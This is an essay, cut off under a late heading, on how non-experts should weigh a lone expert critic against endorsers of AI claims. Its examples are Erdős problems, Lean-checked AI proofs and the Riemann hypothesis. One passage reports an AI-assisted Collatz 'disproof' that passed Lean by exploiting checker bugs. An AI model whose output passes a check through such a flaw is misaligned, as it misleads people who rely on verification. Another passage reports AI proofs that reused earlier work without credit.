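# How Non-Experts Should Weigh Lone Technical Critics of AI Claims

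## The question and an example from October 2025

Most people hear claims about artificial intelligence second-hand. A company announces that its model can do something new, or that it is safe, and researchers, reporters and investors repeat the claim or say nothing about it. Occasionally, one person with the right training objects in public. A non-expert, who cannot judge the technical question directly and must rely on what others say, then has to decide how much weight to give that person against everybody who did not object. This is a problem in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people should form beliefs from what others tell them. It is harder with AI because the systems improve so quickly that a critic can be right about a claim and something very similar can still come true within the year.

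That is roughly what happened to a claim about ten mathematical problems in October 2025.

### "Listed as open"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand questions, some with small cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 on a website called Erdős Problems, which marks each one as open or solved.

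One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

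eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how retelling distorted the claim. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", which described their status on a website. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that mathematicians had not solved them, writing that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated Weil's version.

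Bloom answered on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". The label "open", he explained, "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. He thought the search was useful as it was and wrote, "No need to describe it as something it's not!", as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*.

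The claim lasted a few days at most. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the blunder happened "over the weekend", which would be 18 and 19 October, and Weil had deleted his post by the time her column ran on Wednesday 22 October. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted their mistake. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

### What AI did over the following year

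Some commentators drew broader conclusions from the affair. Olson (2025) opened the column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* by writing that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Landymore advised readers to be skeptical of any industry claim that chatbots make breakthroughs on their own, since ChatGPT seemed only to have copied someone else's work.

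Another mistaken claim soon appeared on Bloom's site. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted what they believed was the first fully autonomous solution of an open Erdős problem by a language model. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem, number 333, in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026, eleven weeks after Weil's post, the pair had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

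For a few months, most of the solutions were rediscoveries and only a few were original. A Google DeepMind team ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, solved four and found old solutions to nine. In February, Scientific American counted about 100 problems that had moved to "solved" since October with help from AI. Most of that help was literature search, but at least two problems were solved by original proofs with little human input. The magazine said AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems.

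On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as *n* raised to a fixed power above 1. Nine mathematicians then worked out a version in which the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

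Bloom was one of the nine. His view is useful because he debunked the first claim and helped to verify this one. In his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), he called the result "both surprising and impressive". On 16 April he had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct people who thought all Erdős problems were trivial. He thought AI would make progress on a couple of them eventually, but "I did not expect this to happen just one month later!" He also had reservations, since a proof of the conjecture would have impressed him more than a construction that refutes it, and he found that the construction taught less about geometry than a proof probably would.

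On 1 August, OpenAI released another ten results, produced by an internal version of a model named Astra. All ten problems had been open for at least a decade, and three came from Erdős's list. OpenAI published every proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the last. As SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) explained, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the answer matters. Bloom called the results "big news" and rated them above the unit distance disproof. He had long criticised the use of his site to measure AI, because so many of its problems were obscure and easy, and the next month he repeated the point with Adamczewski in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a new test for AI models. But he also wrote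 there that the solutions to the unit distance problem and to problems 146 and 183 were "a watershed moment".

The August batch also drew objections. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, complained that the proof about packing spheres in many dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper of his without crediting it. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge said that another headline result combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, so OpenAI was wrong to announce that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. OpenAI changed the wording. Neither objection disputed that the theorems were true, though a reader who saw only the word "misconduct" could easily have thought otherwise.

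The test that Bloom helped to build gives the fullest picture of how common such successes were. He chose 68 hard, open Erdős problems, and the research group Epoch AI ran five models on them with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and five in all after additional attempts with larger budgets. The other four models solved none (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). In early September, a doubter could fairly say that AI failed on most hard problems, but it was riskier to name a class of problems beyond its reach. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had described the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, as being as far out of reach for AI as for humans. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes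 problem about the equations of fluid flow. The announcement prompted De Toffoli and Duede to ask in *After Math* (2026) what was left for mathematicians to do.

So Bloom was right about the October 2025 claim, but anyone who concluded from this that AI could not do such mathematics was wrong by January.

### Who said it, and what exactly they said

In October Bloom was a *lone technical critic*, meaning a person or very small group with relevant skill who publicly disputes a claim that most informed people accept or leave unchallenged. Others soon joined him, which is common when the critic is right and the error is easy to see.

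*Deference* means adopting someone's view because they hold it, without judging their reasons. A person can defer to an individual as well as to a majority. Someone who believed Weil because OpenAI's mathematicians were repeating him was deferring, and so was someone who changed their mind because Bloom runs the website. The first reader was relying on a *collective judgment*, which is whatever a group comes to believe, whether expressed as a consensus, an average of estimates or a price in a betting market. How informative such a judgment is depends on whether the members looked at the evidence themselves. OpenAI's researchers were all describing one search, so five posts about it carried little more information than one. In the extreme case, called an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

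Bloom offered a *point refutation*, a criticism that identifies a specific error in a specific claim. Olson and Landymore moved on to *broad skepticism*, a general view that AI cannot do something, will not improve, or is not dangerous. No later model can change the fact that GPT-5 did not solve those ten problems, but broad skepticism is at least partly a forecast and has to be checked against each new model. People move from the refutation to the forecast without noticing because both sound like "the critics were right".

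The slide is partly justified, because an embarrassing error is evidence about the people who made it. Landymore was sensible to take OpenAI's announcements that autumn with a grain of salt. Seven months later the company had outside mathematicians check the unit distance proof and comment on it in a companion paper. But an outsider can infer rather little about what the next model will do from carelessness in describing an earlier one.

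Bloom's post also gave two reasons to doubt the claim, which non-experts should keep separate. The first was that a mathematician who knows these problems rejected it. The second was his argument that solutions were already in print, and that the label "open" meant only that he didn't know of one. Believing him because of his expertise is deference. Following his argument takes less deference, or none, because a reader with no mathematics can check that an old paper exists and predates GPT-5, though not whether it really proves the theorem.

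Two smaller episodes on Bloom's site show that a person's standing can be a poor guide to whether they are right. The user who overturned the Christmas claim didn't need any standing, because the 1977 paper was enough evidence, and Barreto conceded. About a month earlier, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, had posted progress on problem 1102. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, replied that the argument had a flaw. After a quick exchange, Tao wrote that he now saw how the argument worked. An onlooker who went by reputation would have wrongly sided with Tao.

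A person's word can still be worth a great deal on a question they are well placed to answer. Nobody was better placed than Bloom to explain what "open" meant on his own website, but he had much less authority to predict what models would do the following spring, as he cheerfully admitted in May.

### How far one objection should move a belief

The standard tool for this is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a non-expert thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and then a critic raises an objection of a kind that is four times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then one quarter, and the non-expert's confidence in the claim should fall to about 37%.

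Among 100 claims that each deserve 70% confidence, 70 should be true and 30 false. If critics of this sort object to one in ten of the true claims and four in ten of the false ones, they object to 7 true claims and 12 false ones. So 7 of the 19 claims that met an objection are true, or 37%. The result is the same for any pair of rates where the rate for false claims is four times the rate for true ones. In odds, 70:30 multiplied by 1:4 is 7:12.

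An objection that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true is strong evidence, but it still leaves the claim with a better than one-in-three chance of being true. If a critic objects to every announcement, true or false, that ratio is one, and the objection shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

The ratio depends on the claim as well as the critic. Bloom's post was close to decisive against Weil's statement, because if the ten problems had been unsolved, there would have been no papers solving them. The same post was much weaker evidence against the claim that AI would solve some open Erdős problem within a year, because a company executive might misdescribe a literature search whether or not that was about to happen. If the blunder was, say, 1.2 times as likely in a world where AI would fail as in one where it would succeed, someone who had thought success 70% likely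 should have lowered that estimate to about 66%. Many people seem to have lowered theirs much further.

In practice, non-experts aren't given the ratio, and the three main answers to the problem differ over where to get one. The first is to side with the weight of informed opinion, because a single objector is more often mistaken than a large number of competent people who have considered the same question. The second is to follow a critic who shows a checkable error, because once others can verify the mistake, it no longer matters how many people overlooked it. The third is to decline to choose between experts, since someone who cannot judge the question may have no sound way of judging the experts either.

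Each answer depends on whether the people endorsing a claim judged it independently, whether outsiders can recognise a reliable critic, and how past critics of AI claims have fared.

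## The case for siding with the weight of informed opinion

Someone who puts their bins out and sees none on the rest of the street will probably decide, without checking the council's schedule, that they have the wrong day, because one household is more likely to be wrong than a whole street. People who side with informed opinion think non-experts should reason the same way in most disputes between a lone critic and a large number of competent people. They can admit that some lone critics were right, but add that people tell stories about those critics and forget the ones who were wrong.

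### The equal-weight view

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines two friends at a horse race who consider each other equally good judges of races. When the race ends, one is confident that Horse A won and the other is just as confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks each should now put the chance of being right at 50%. Suppose one of them could reasonably stay 70% confident. After a hundred such disagreements, without learning any of the results, she could conclude that she had been right about seventy times and was therefore the better judge. But she has only compared her verdicts with her friend's, which can't show whose were correct. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping, and Elga thinks any view that permits it must be wrong.

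Elga calls his position the equal-weight view. When a person learns that someone disagrees with her, she should be as confident that she is right as she would have expected to be before the disagreement, setting aside her own reasoning about the disputed question. Despite the name, this means 50% confidence only when she regards the other person as an equal. If she would have expected an adviser to be right in four out of five of their disagreements, she should be 20% confident in her own answer. The circumstances of the disagreement also matter. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably trust her own sum, because she would have expected beforehand that such an absurd answer was the mistaken one.

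Elga argues that when a person disagrees with ninety-nine peers who reached their views independently, her own assessment "should be swamped." He appeals to an effect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If each member of a group is right more often than not, and they judge separately, the majority is right more often than any one of them.

A non-expert has no verdict of their own on a technical question, so the equal-weight view mainly requires them to rate the speakers before looking at who took which side. A reader breaks this rule if they think little of Thomas Bloom until he embarrasses a company they dislike, and then think highly of him. Elga does not say how high the ratings should be, and calls that question "huge, difficult, and domain-specific".

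Elga also allows that some disagreements can persist. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann does not regard Beth as an equal on the subject because she thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Similarly, someone convinced that AI companies always exaggerate will rate a company's supporters low on any new claim, while someone impressed by AI's progress over the past two years will rate the critics low, and both can be following the equal-weight view. Elga accepts such results, though he adds that his view still requires much more deference than most people show.

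### Epistemic modesty

In a debate with Habryka, Gregory Lewis defended a stronger version called epistemic modesty, the policy of adopting the idealised consensus view of the relevant experts (Lewis and Habryka 2018). On his account, a person's own impression of the arguments should count for no more than that of anyone else who is equally well informed, so for most people on most subjects it should count for almost nothing.

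On this view, people's opinions are like instrument readings. An engineer with ten poor thermometers would average their readings, and it would be odd to give one extra weight because it was hers. An expert's opinion already reflects the arguments the expert knows about, so an outsider who adjusts the consensus to fit a striking argument will usually count that argument twice. Someone with a new argument can test it by telling the experts and seeing whether they change their minds.

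Bloom's objection passed that test. OpenAI's researchers conceded within days, so a non-expert who waited for them to do so would have been wrong only briefly. Waiting does more harm when the experts have a reason not to concede, or when no recognized expert examines the objection.

Oliver Habryka, who designs online discussion platforms, agreed with much of the philosophy but doubted that people could apply it, because they would first have to decide who the experts are. Lewis himself noted that philosophers in general lean towards atheism, while philosophers of religion, who have thought about God the most, lean strongly towards theism, at least in the United States. He admitted that people can redefine the expert class until it gives the answer they want. The choice of experts is just as open for AI claims. For the ten Erdős problems, the experts might have been the people who build language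 models or the mathematicians who knew the problems. For a forecast, they might be superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Habryka said he would be torn between trusting a good physicist and trusting a superforecaster even on whether cold fusion is possible.

His other worry was that people who all defer to one another pass errors along. Defenders of modesty sensibly suggest that people keep two estimates, one from their own reading of the evidence and one that takes everyone else's views into account, and publish the first. A modest expert could then object to a claim in public while privately thinking it more likely true than false, so non-experts should not assume that a critic thinks the claim is probably false.

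Strong modesty also seems to undermine itself, since few epistemologists accept it and a modest person should defer to them. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, conceded that a policy of giving ground on every subject can yield incoherent advice, and recommended giving ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. This exception is inelegant, but it makes no difference to a non-expert judging a claim in mathematics or software.

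The blogger Chris Hallquist turned the general idea into a rule of thumb. When experts agree almost unanimously, their view should nearly always outweigh any other evidence a non-expert thinks they have. A strong majority still counts for a lot, though other evidence can outweigh it, and a bare majority is only weak evidence. He made an exception for groups whose opinion an outsider could have predicted from facts unrelated to whether the claim is true.

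Godfrey (2013), in *When Trusting the Expert Consensus Is Wrong*, objected to Hallquist's conclusion about biblical scholars on much the same ground, arguing that any scholar who decided that Jesus never existed would be an outcast among colleagues who feel a need to appease Christians. The obvious parallel in AI is a company's own staff. Anyone could have predicted that OpenAI's researchers would welcome good news about GPT-5, whether or not it was true.

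*Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* makes the more extreme argument that laypeople should actively avoid voices that contradict an expert consensus, because false claims influence people in ways they can neither prevent nor correct. On this view, non-experts who listen to dissenters in order to judge them overrate their own ability to resist false claims. The argument has some force on a question like climate change, where the consensus has had decades to form, but new AI claims rarely come with a consensus. A person who followed this policy in October 2025 would have had to decide which of two groups of qualified people represented the consensus, and might well have avoided Bloom.

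### Eight endorsers against one critic

Suppose a non-expert starts at even odds on a claim. Eight people endorse it, each of whom gets such questions right 65% of the time. One critic, who gets them right 75% of the time, rejects it.

An endorser who is right 65% of the time is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the eight endorsers' errors are unrelated, these ratios multiply to about 141. The critic's rejection is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, which reduces the ratio to about 47. Starting from even odds, the claim is then about 98% likely to be true. A single critic would have to be right more than 99% of the time to cancel out the eight endorsements.

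If all eight are repeating one source, they count as one endorser. The odds then favour the critic by 3 to 1.86, or about 1.6 to 1, and the claim has a 38% chance of being true. Two independent endorsers would be just enough to make the claim more likely true than not, at odds of about 1.15 to 1. With a critic of this quality, a second independent judgment matters a great deal, while having more people repeat the first one hardly matters.

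When people may have copied one another, unanimity is a little suspicious. Eight independent judges who are each right 65% of the time would all endorse a true claim only about 3% of the time, whereas eight people who copied one such judge would all endorse it 65% of the time. Suppose a non-expert is 90% sure that eight people judged independently and 10% sure that they all copied one person. If all eight endorse the claim, copying becomes so much more probable that the non-expert should side with the critic, by about 1.1 to 1. Another possible explanation is that the question is easier than the 65% figure implies, since eight independent people who are each right 95% of the time would all endorse a true claim about two times in three.

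### Why a critic nearly always turns up

A claim with a large enough audience will attract critics whether or not it is sound. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people read a true claim and each have a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to it. About ten should object, and the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A false claim will attract critics too, so the mere existence of a critic is almost no evidence either way.

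How a non-expert came across a critic makes a large difference. Suppose that, of a thousand qualified people, about 300 would object to a claim if it were false and about ten would object if it were true. If a non-expert picks one qualified friend in advance and she objects, her objection is evidence of 30 to 1 against the claim. If a reporter searched the thousand for an objector and found the same woman, the non-expert would learn almost nothing from her objection. The number of objectors would be informative, but non-experts seldom see it. Most people who disagree with an announcement never write about it, and a news report may quote one critic whether the claim is true or false.

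The same filter applies to endorsements. If a thousand qualified people read a company's false claim, the company can usually find eight who believe it. The eight endorsers above therefore deserve full weight only if nobody chose them because they agreed.

This argument is only about how much can be inferred from a critic's existence, not from evidence the critic produces, such as the published solutions Bloom pointed to.

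### Averaging opinions and choosing one expert

Many disputes about AI concern a quantity or a probability, and in those cases a non-expert can average the competing estimates. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, who study decision-making, explained in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006) why this works better than most people expect. When one estimate is too high and the other too low, they "bracket" the truth, and averaging them partly cancels the errors.

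With the extra attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's test. Suppose two people had guessed that number in advance. If they guessed 2 and 12, they were off by 3 and 7, but their average, 7, was off by only 2. If they guessed 8 and 12, both were too high, and their average, 10, was off by 5. In either case, someone who picked one of the two guesses at random should expect to be off by 5. Averaging is never worse, on average, than picking at random, and it is better whenever the guesses fall on both sides of the true answer. Larrick and Soll found that many people think averaging can only produce average performance.

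Choosing the better of two judges can be more accurate than averaging them, but only under demanding conditions. If both judges are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the average is more accurate than the better judge unless the other's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 1.3. Choosing one judge is therefore more accurate when that judge is much better, the two tend to err in the same direction, and the non-expert knows which one is better.

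Averaging more people's estimates reduces error, though correlated errors limit the improvement. The average of 100 independent estimates has a tenth of the typical individual's error. But if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average's error can't fall below half of an individual's, however many people are included.

In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick studied a compromise between following the single best judge and averaging everybody. They ranked judges by a rough sign of ability, such as recent accuracy, and averaged the estimates of about the top five. These small crowds did well across a wide range of conditions, while each of the alternatives did badly in some. This is moderately encouraging for lone critics. A critic with a good record belongs in the select crowd, where he gets a fifth of the weight rather than the thousandth he would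 get in a crowd of a thousand, but he still doesn't settle the matter alone.

Averaging can also give a very different answer from the multiplication in the eight-endorser example. Suppose eight endorsers each put the probability of a claim at 65% and the critic puts it at 25%. The average of the nine is 61%, but multiplying their odds gives 98%. Multiplying is correct if each person has separate evidence, because then nobody's estimate already includes what the others know. Averaging is closer to correct if they all studied the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. When a lab publishes a demonstration and everybody comments on it, averaging is the better model, and broad agreement justifies much less than 98% confidence.

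### Goldman and Coady on numbers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, showed that an extra endorser can add nothing at all. A guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour does not become more credible when a third and fourth person pass on what they heard from the same place. Goldman proved the point with likelihood ratios. If one expert, X, believes a claim H and then another, Y, believes it as well, the ratio for the pair is

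[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

The part before the multiplication sign is the support X's opinion gives alone, and the part after it is what Y adds. If Y is a disciple who agrees with X whether H is true or false, Y's part is 1/1, which leaves the total unchanged. A disciple who agrees only 80% of the time in either case contributes 0.8/0.8, which also equals one. Goldman calls both kinds of disciple non-discriminating reflectors. Y adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

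Y can do this without starting from scratch. Suppose Y reads X's argument, always accepts it when it is correct, and catches the mistake half the time when it is wrong. Y's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, slightly more than the 1.86 from an independent endorser who is right 65% of the time. A careful referee who works entirely from someone else's proof can therefore provide stronger evidence than someone with an independent opinion.

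Goldman considered agreement among experts as one of five kinds of evidence. He allowed that a novice might be right to side with the majority when almost all the experts agree and the novice has reason to think each is somewhat reliable and partly independent of the others, but he thought such cases rare. When opinion is more evenly divided, a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists just because creationists were more numerous.

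The philosopher David Coady replied that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now* under the same title, explains that the reply depends on meta-expertise, the ability to tell who is an expert. A climate scientist who has not studied a particular question still knows which colleagues to trust on it. If most climate scientists follow a few colleagues, their choice of whom to follow is evidence, even if they then accept everything those colleagues believe. Alexandra finds this persuasive. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, point out that experts' beliefs depend on other experts' work, so discounting every dependent belief could make it unreasonable to side with a scientific majority.

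Coady's reply gives followers' agreement some weight, but only up to a limit. Suppose a non-expert thinks a source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning right 50% of the time. The source's endorsement of a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If a follower who can always tell good sources from worthless ones adopts the source's view, the non-expert can infer that the source is good, and the ratio rises to 9, although the follower never examined the claim. More followers of this kind add nothing. If followers are only fairly good at spotting reliable sources, it takes more of them to get close to 9, but no number of them can raise the ratio further, because they can show at most that the source is good, and a good source is still wrong 10% of the time.

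Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, reached a compatible answer while defending the idea that some opinions should not count. He disagreed with Jennifer Lackey, who had argued that people who copy sensibly do add support, because they have checked either the answer or the person they are copying. Barnett's test is whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. Suppose a student copies Beth's exam answer only if he thinks she is reliable. His copying is informative to an outsider who did not know whether he would trust her, but it adds nothing for one who already knew that he did.

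The number of people who agree still matters, but only to the extent that they separately checked the claim or its source. By this measure, the mathematicians who went through OpenAI's unit distance proof in 2026 together carry a good deal of weight, unlike the researchers who repeated Weil's post.

People who haven't copied each other can also fail to provide independent checks. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and Dawn, who uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should give even odds, because the millions of judgments count as only one use of one method. A thousand researchers who believe a model is safe because it passed the same test are in much the same position, even if they have never spoken to each other. If one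 critic disagreed because of a different, equally reliable test, the odds would be even.

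## The case for following a critic who shows a checkable error

So far a critic's objection has counted as one more opinion, but some critics, like Thomas Bloom with his published solutions, point to something that other people can look up. The argument for following a critic like this, even against a large majority, has three premises:

1. An endorsement reports a judgment, so it is only as good as the person judging.
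2. Other people can confirm a demonstrated error for themselves, without trusting the critic.
3. Once they have confirmed it, the number of endorsers no longer matters.

### Testing the premises

One person may write "this looks right" after checking every line of a proof, while another may write it only because they like the author. Critics also differ in how much they have checked. An expert who calls a claim obviously wrong without explaining why has only reported a judgment. The premise about endorsements is therefore a reason to give more weight to whoever has shown their work, whether they support the claim or criticise it.

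Credentials also matter less once someone has shown an error. *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, by the philosopher Miriam Solomon, describes how the historian Naomi Oreskes defended the consensus on climate change by pointing out that its public opponents had not contributed to the peer-reviewed literature. That is a reasonable way to filter opinions, but using it on demonstrated errors would throw away good evidence.

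Confirming an error is usually much easier than finding it. An example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) needs only school algebra. Someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and argues that it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². A critic replies that at x = 0 the original expression is 1 but the factorised one is −1. Any reader can confirm this in a few seconds, and it shows that the proof is wrong even if a thousand professors have approved it.

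But they were wrong only about the proof. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so the theorem is true. A counterexample would have refuted the theorem, but this error only removes one reason for believing it. The opinions of people who believed it for other reasons still count.

Most errors in technical claims are hard for non-experts to see. They can only go by other people who say they have confirmed the mistake, so they are trusting those checkers instead of the critic. This is better only if the checkers have no stake in the dispute and work separately.

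Endorsements still matter after checkers report an error. Suppose the eight independent endorsers from the earlier example have approved a step in an argument, which favours the step by 141 to 1. Checkers then report an error in that step, and their report is 1,000 times as probable if the error is real as if it isn't. Someone who started at even odds should be about 88% sure of the error, compared with 99.9% if nobody had endorsed the step. The endorsers usually settle the matter by looking again. If they concede, as OpenAI's researchers did in October 2025, their earlier approval is no longer evidence for the step. If they examine the alleged error and still disagree, a non-expert has a reason to doubt the checkers.

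### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to replacing trust with checking. The strongest case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with the company's model Claude.

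Almost everything a non-expert would normally go by counted against Alpöge. Andreas Maier (2026) recalled in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he published no paper because a prose version had run past 250,000 pages. He released only code in the proof-checking language Lean, about 17 million lines with no comments.

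The next day, the communities around Lean and its library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could move so quickly because they knew exactly what to check. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any such proof in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

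*Does the formal statement match the theorem in words?* Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, which makes the Lean statement false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have shaped it to suit his proof.

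*Does the code compile?* Code compiles if Lean can process every file without errors. Few people own a computer that can do this for a very long proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By 21 November dozens of people had compiled the Riemann proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who posted his results as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), found no errors in any of the proof's 175,187 files.

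The code might not prove that statement, because somebody could redefine a term deep inside millions of lines and make the final theorem trivial. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contained only the hypothesis and relied only on Mathlib. They then used two independent programs to compare it with what Alpöge had proved, and it matched exactly.

*Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?* A proof had done so four months earlier. In July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof passed Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, and a separate checker called nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026),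 explained that the disproof relied on a bug in the kernel and got past nanoda because of an unrelated bug in a week-old copy of that checker. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "False", which meant that Lean was accepting a contradiction. De Moura's team had a fix within an hour.

Gopinathan was one person challenging two proof checkers, but nobody had to decide how reliable he was, because anyone could run his example and see Lean accept an absurdity.

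Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took a pessimistic view of the same bug, writing that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past the main kernel. De Moura thought that independent checking still worked, because the false proof had needed two different bugs, but that users had to keep both programs up to date. Lean's developers then added more checkers, and de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes two of them. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent, and con-ron is a version of it in another programming language.

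Both accepted the Riemann proof. They aren't entirely independent of it, since Claude worked on the proof and also wrote con-leche, under close human supervision. But nanoda and another checker, lean4lean, which have different authors, also accepted it.

### Who still has to trust whom

Someone who can't run Lean still relies on the people who did. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, wrote a week before the announcement that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). He is right, though this authority's mistakes are unusually easy to expose. The checkers needed no knowledge of number theory, and many had no connection with Anthropic. Any of them could have become famous by finding a failure.

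The dozens of successful compilations all used the same code and much the same software, so they are not dozens of separate reasons to believe the theorem. They are still very good evidence that nobody was lying about the result. The remaining doubt is about Lean and the formal statement, and the other checkers and the old Mathlib definition remove most of it.

Checking does not show why the hypothesis is true, and at the time of the announcement, nobody could explain the proof from end to end. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons that don't depend on testimony, since in principle one person can go through a proof alone. No person can do that with 17 million lines, so for now mathematicians, like everyone else, have to take the result on other people's word.

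Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, who writes the blog Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. Calegari thinks that proof and understanding used to arrive together and are now "two quite different things". People may also come to understand a proof later. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* in October 2026. A non-expert who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true loses nothing while experts work to understand the proof.

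### Masullo's 940 pages

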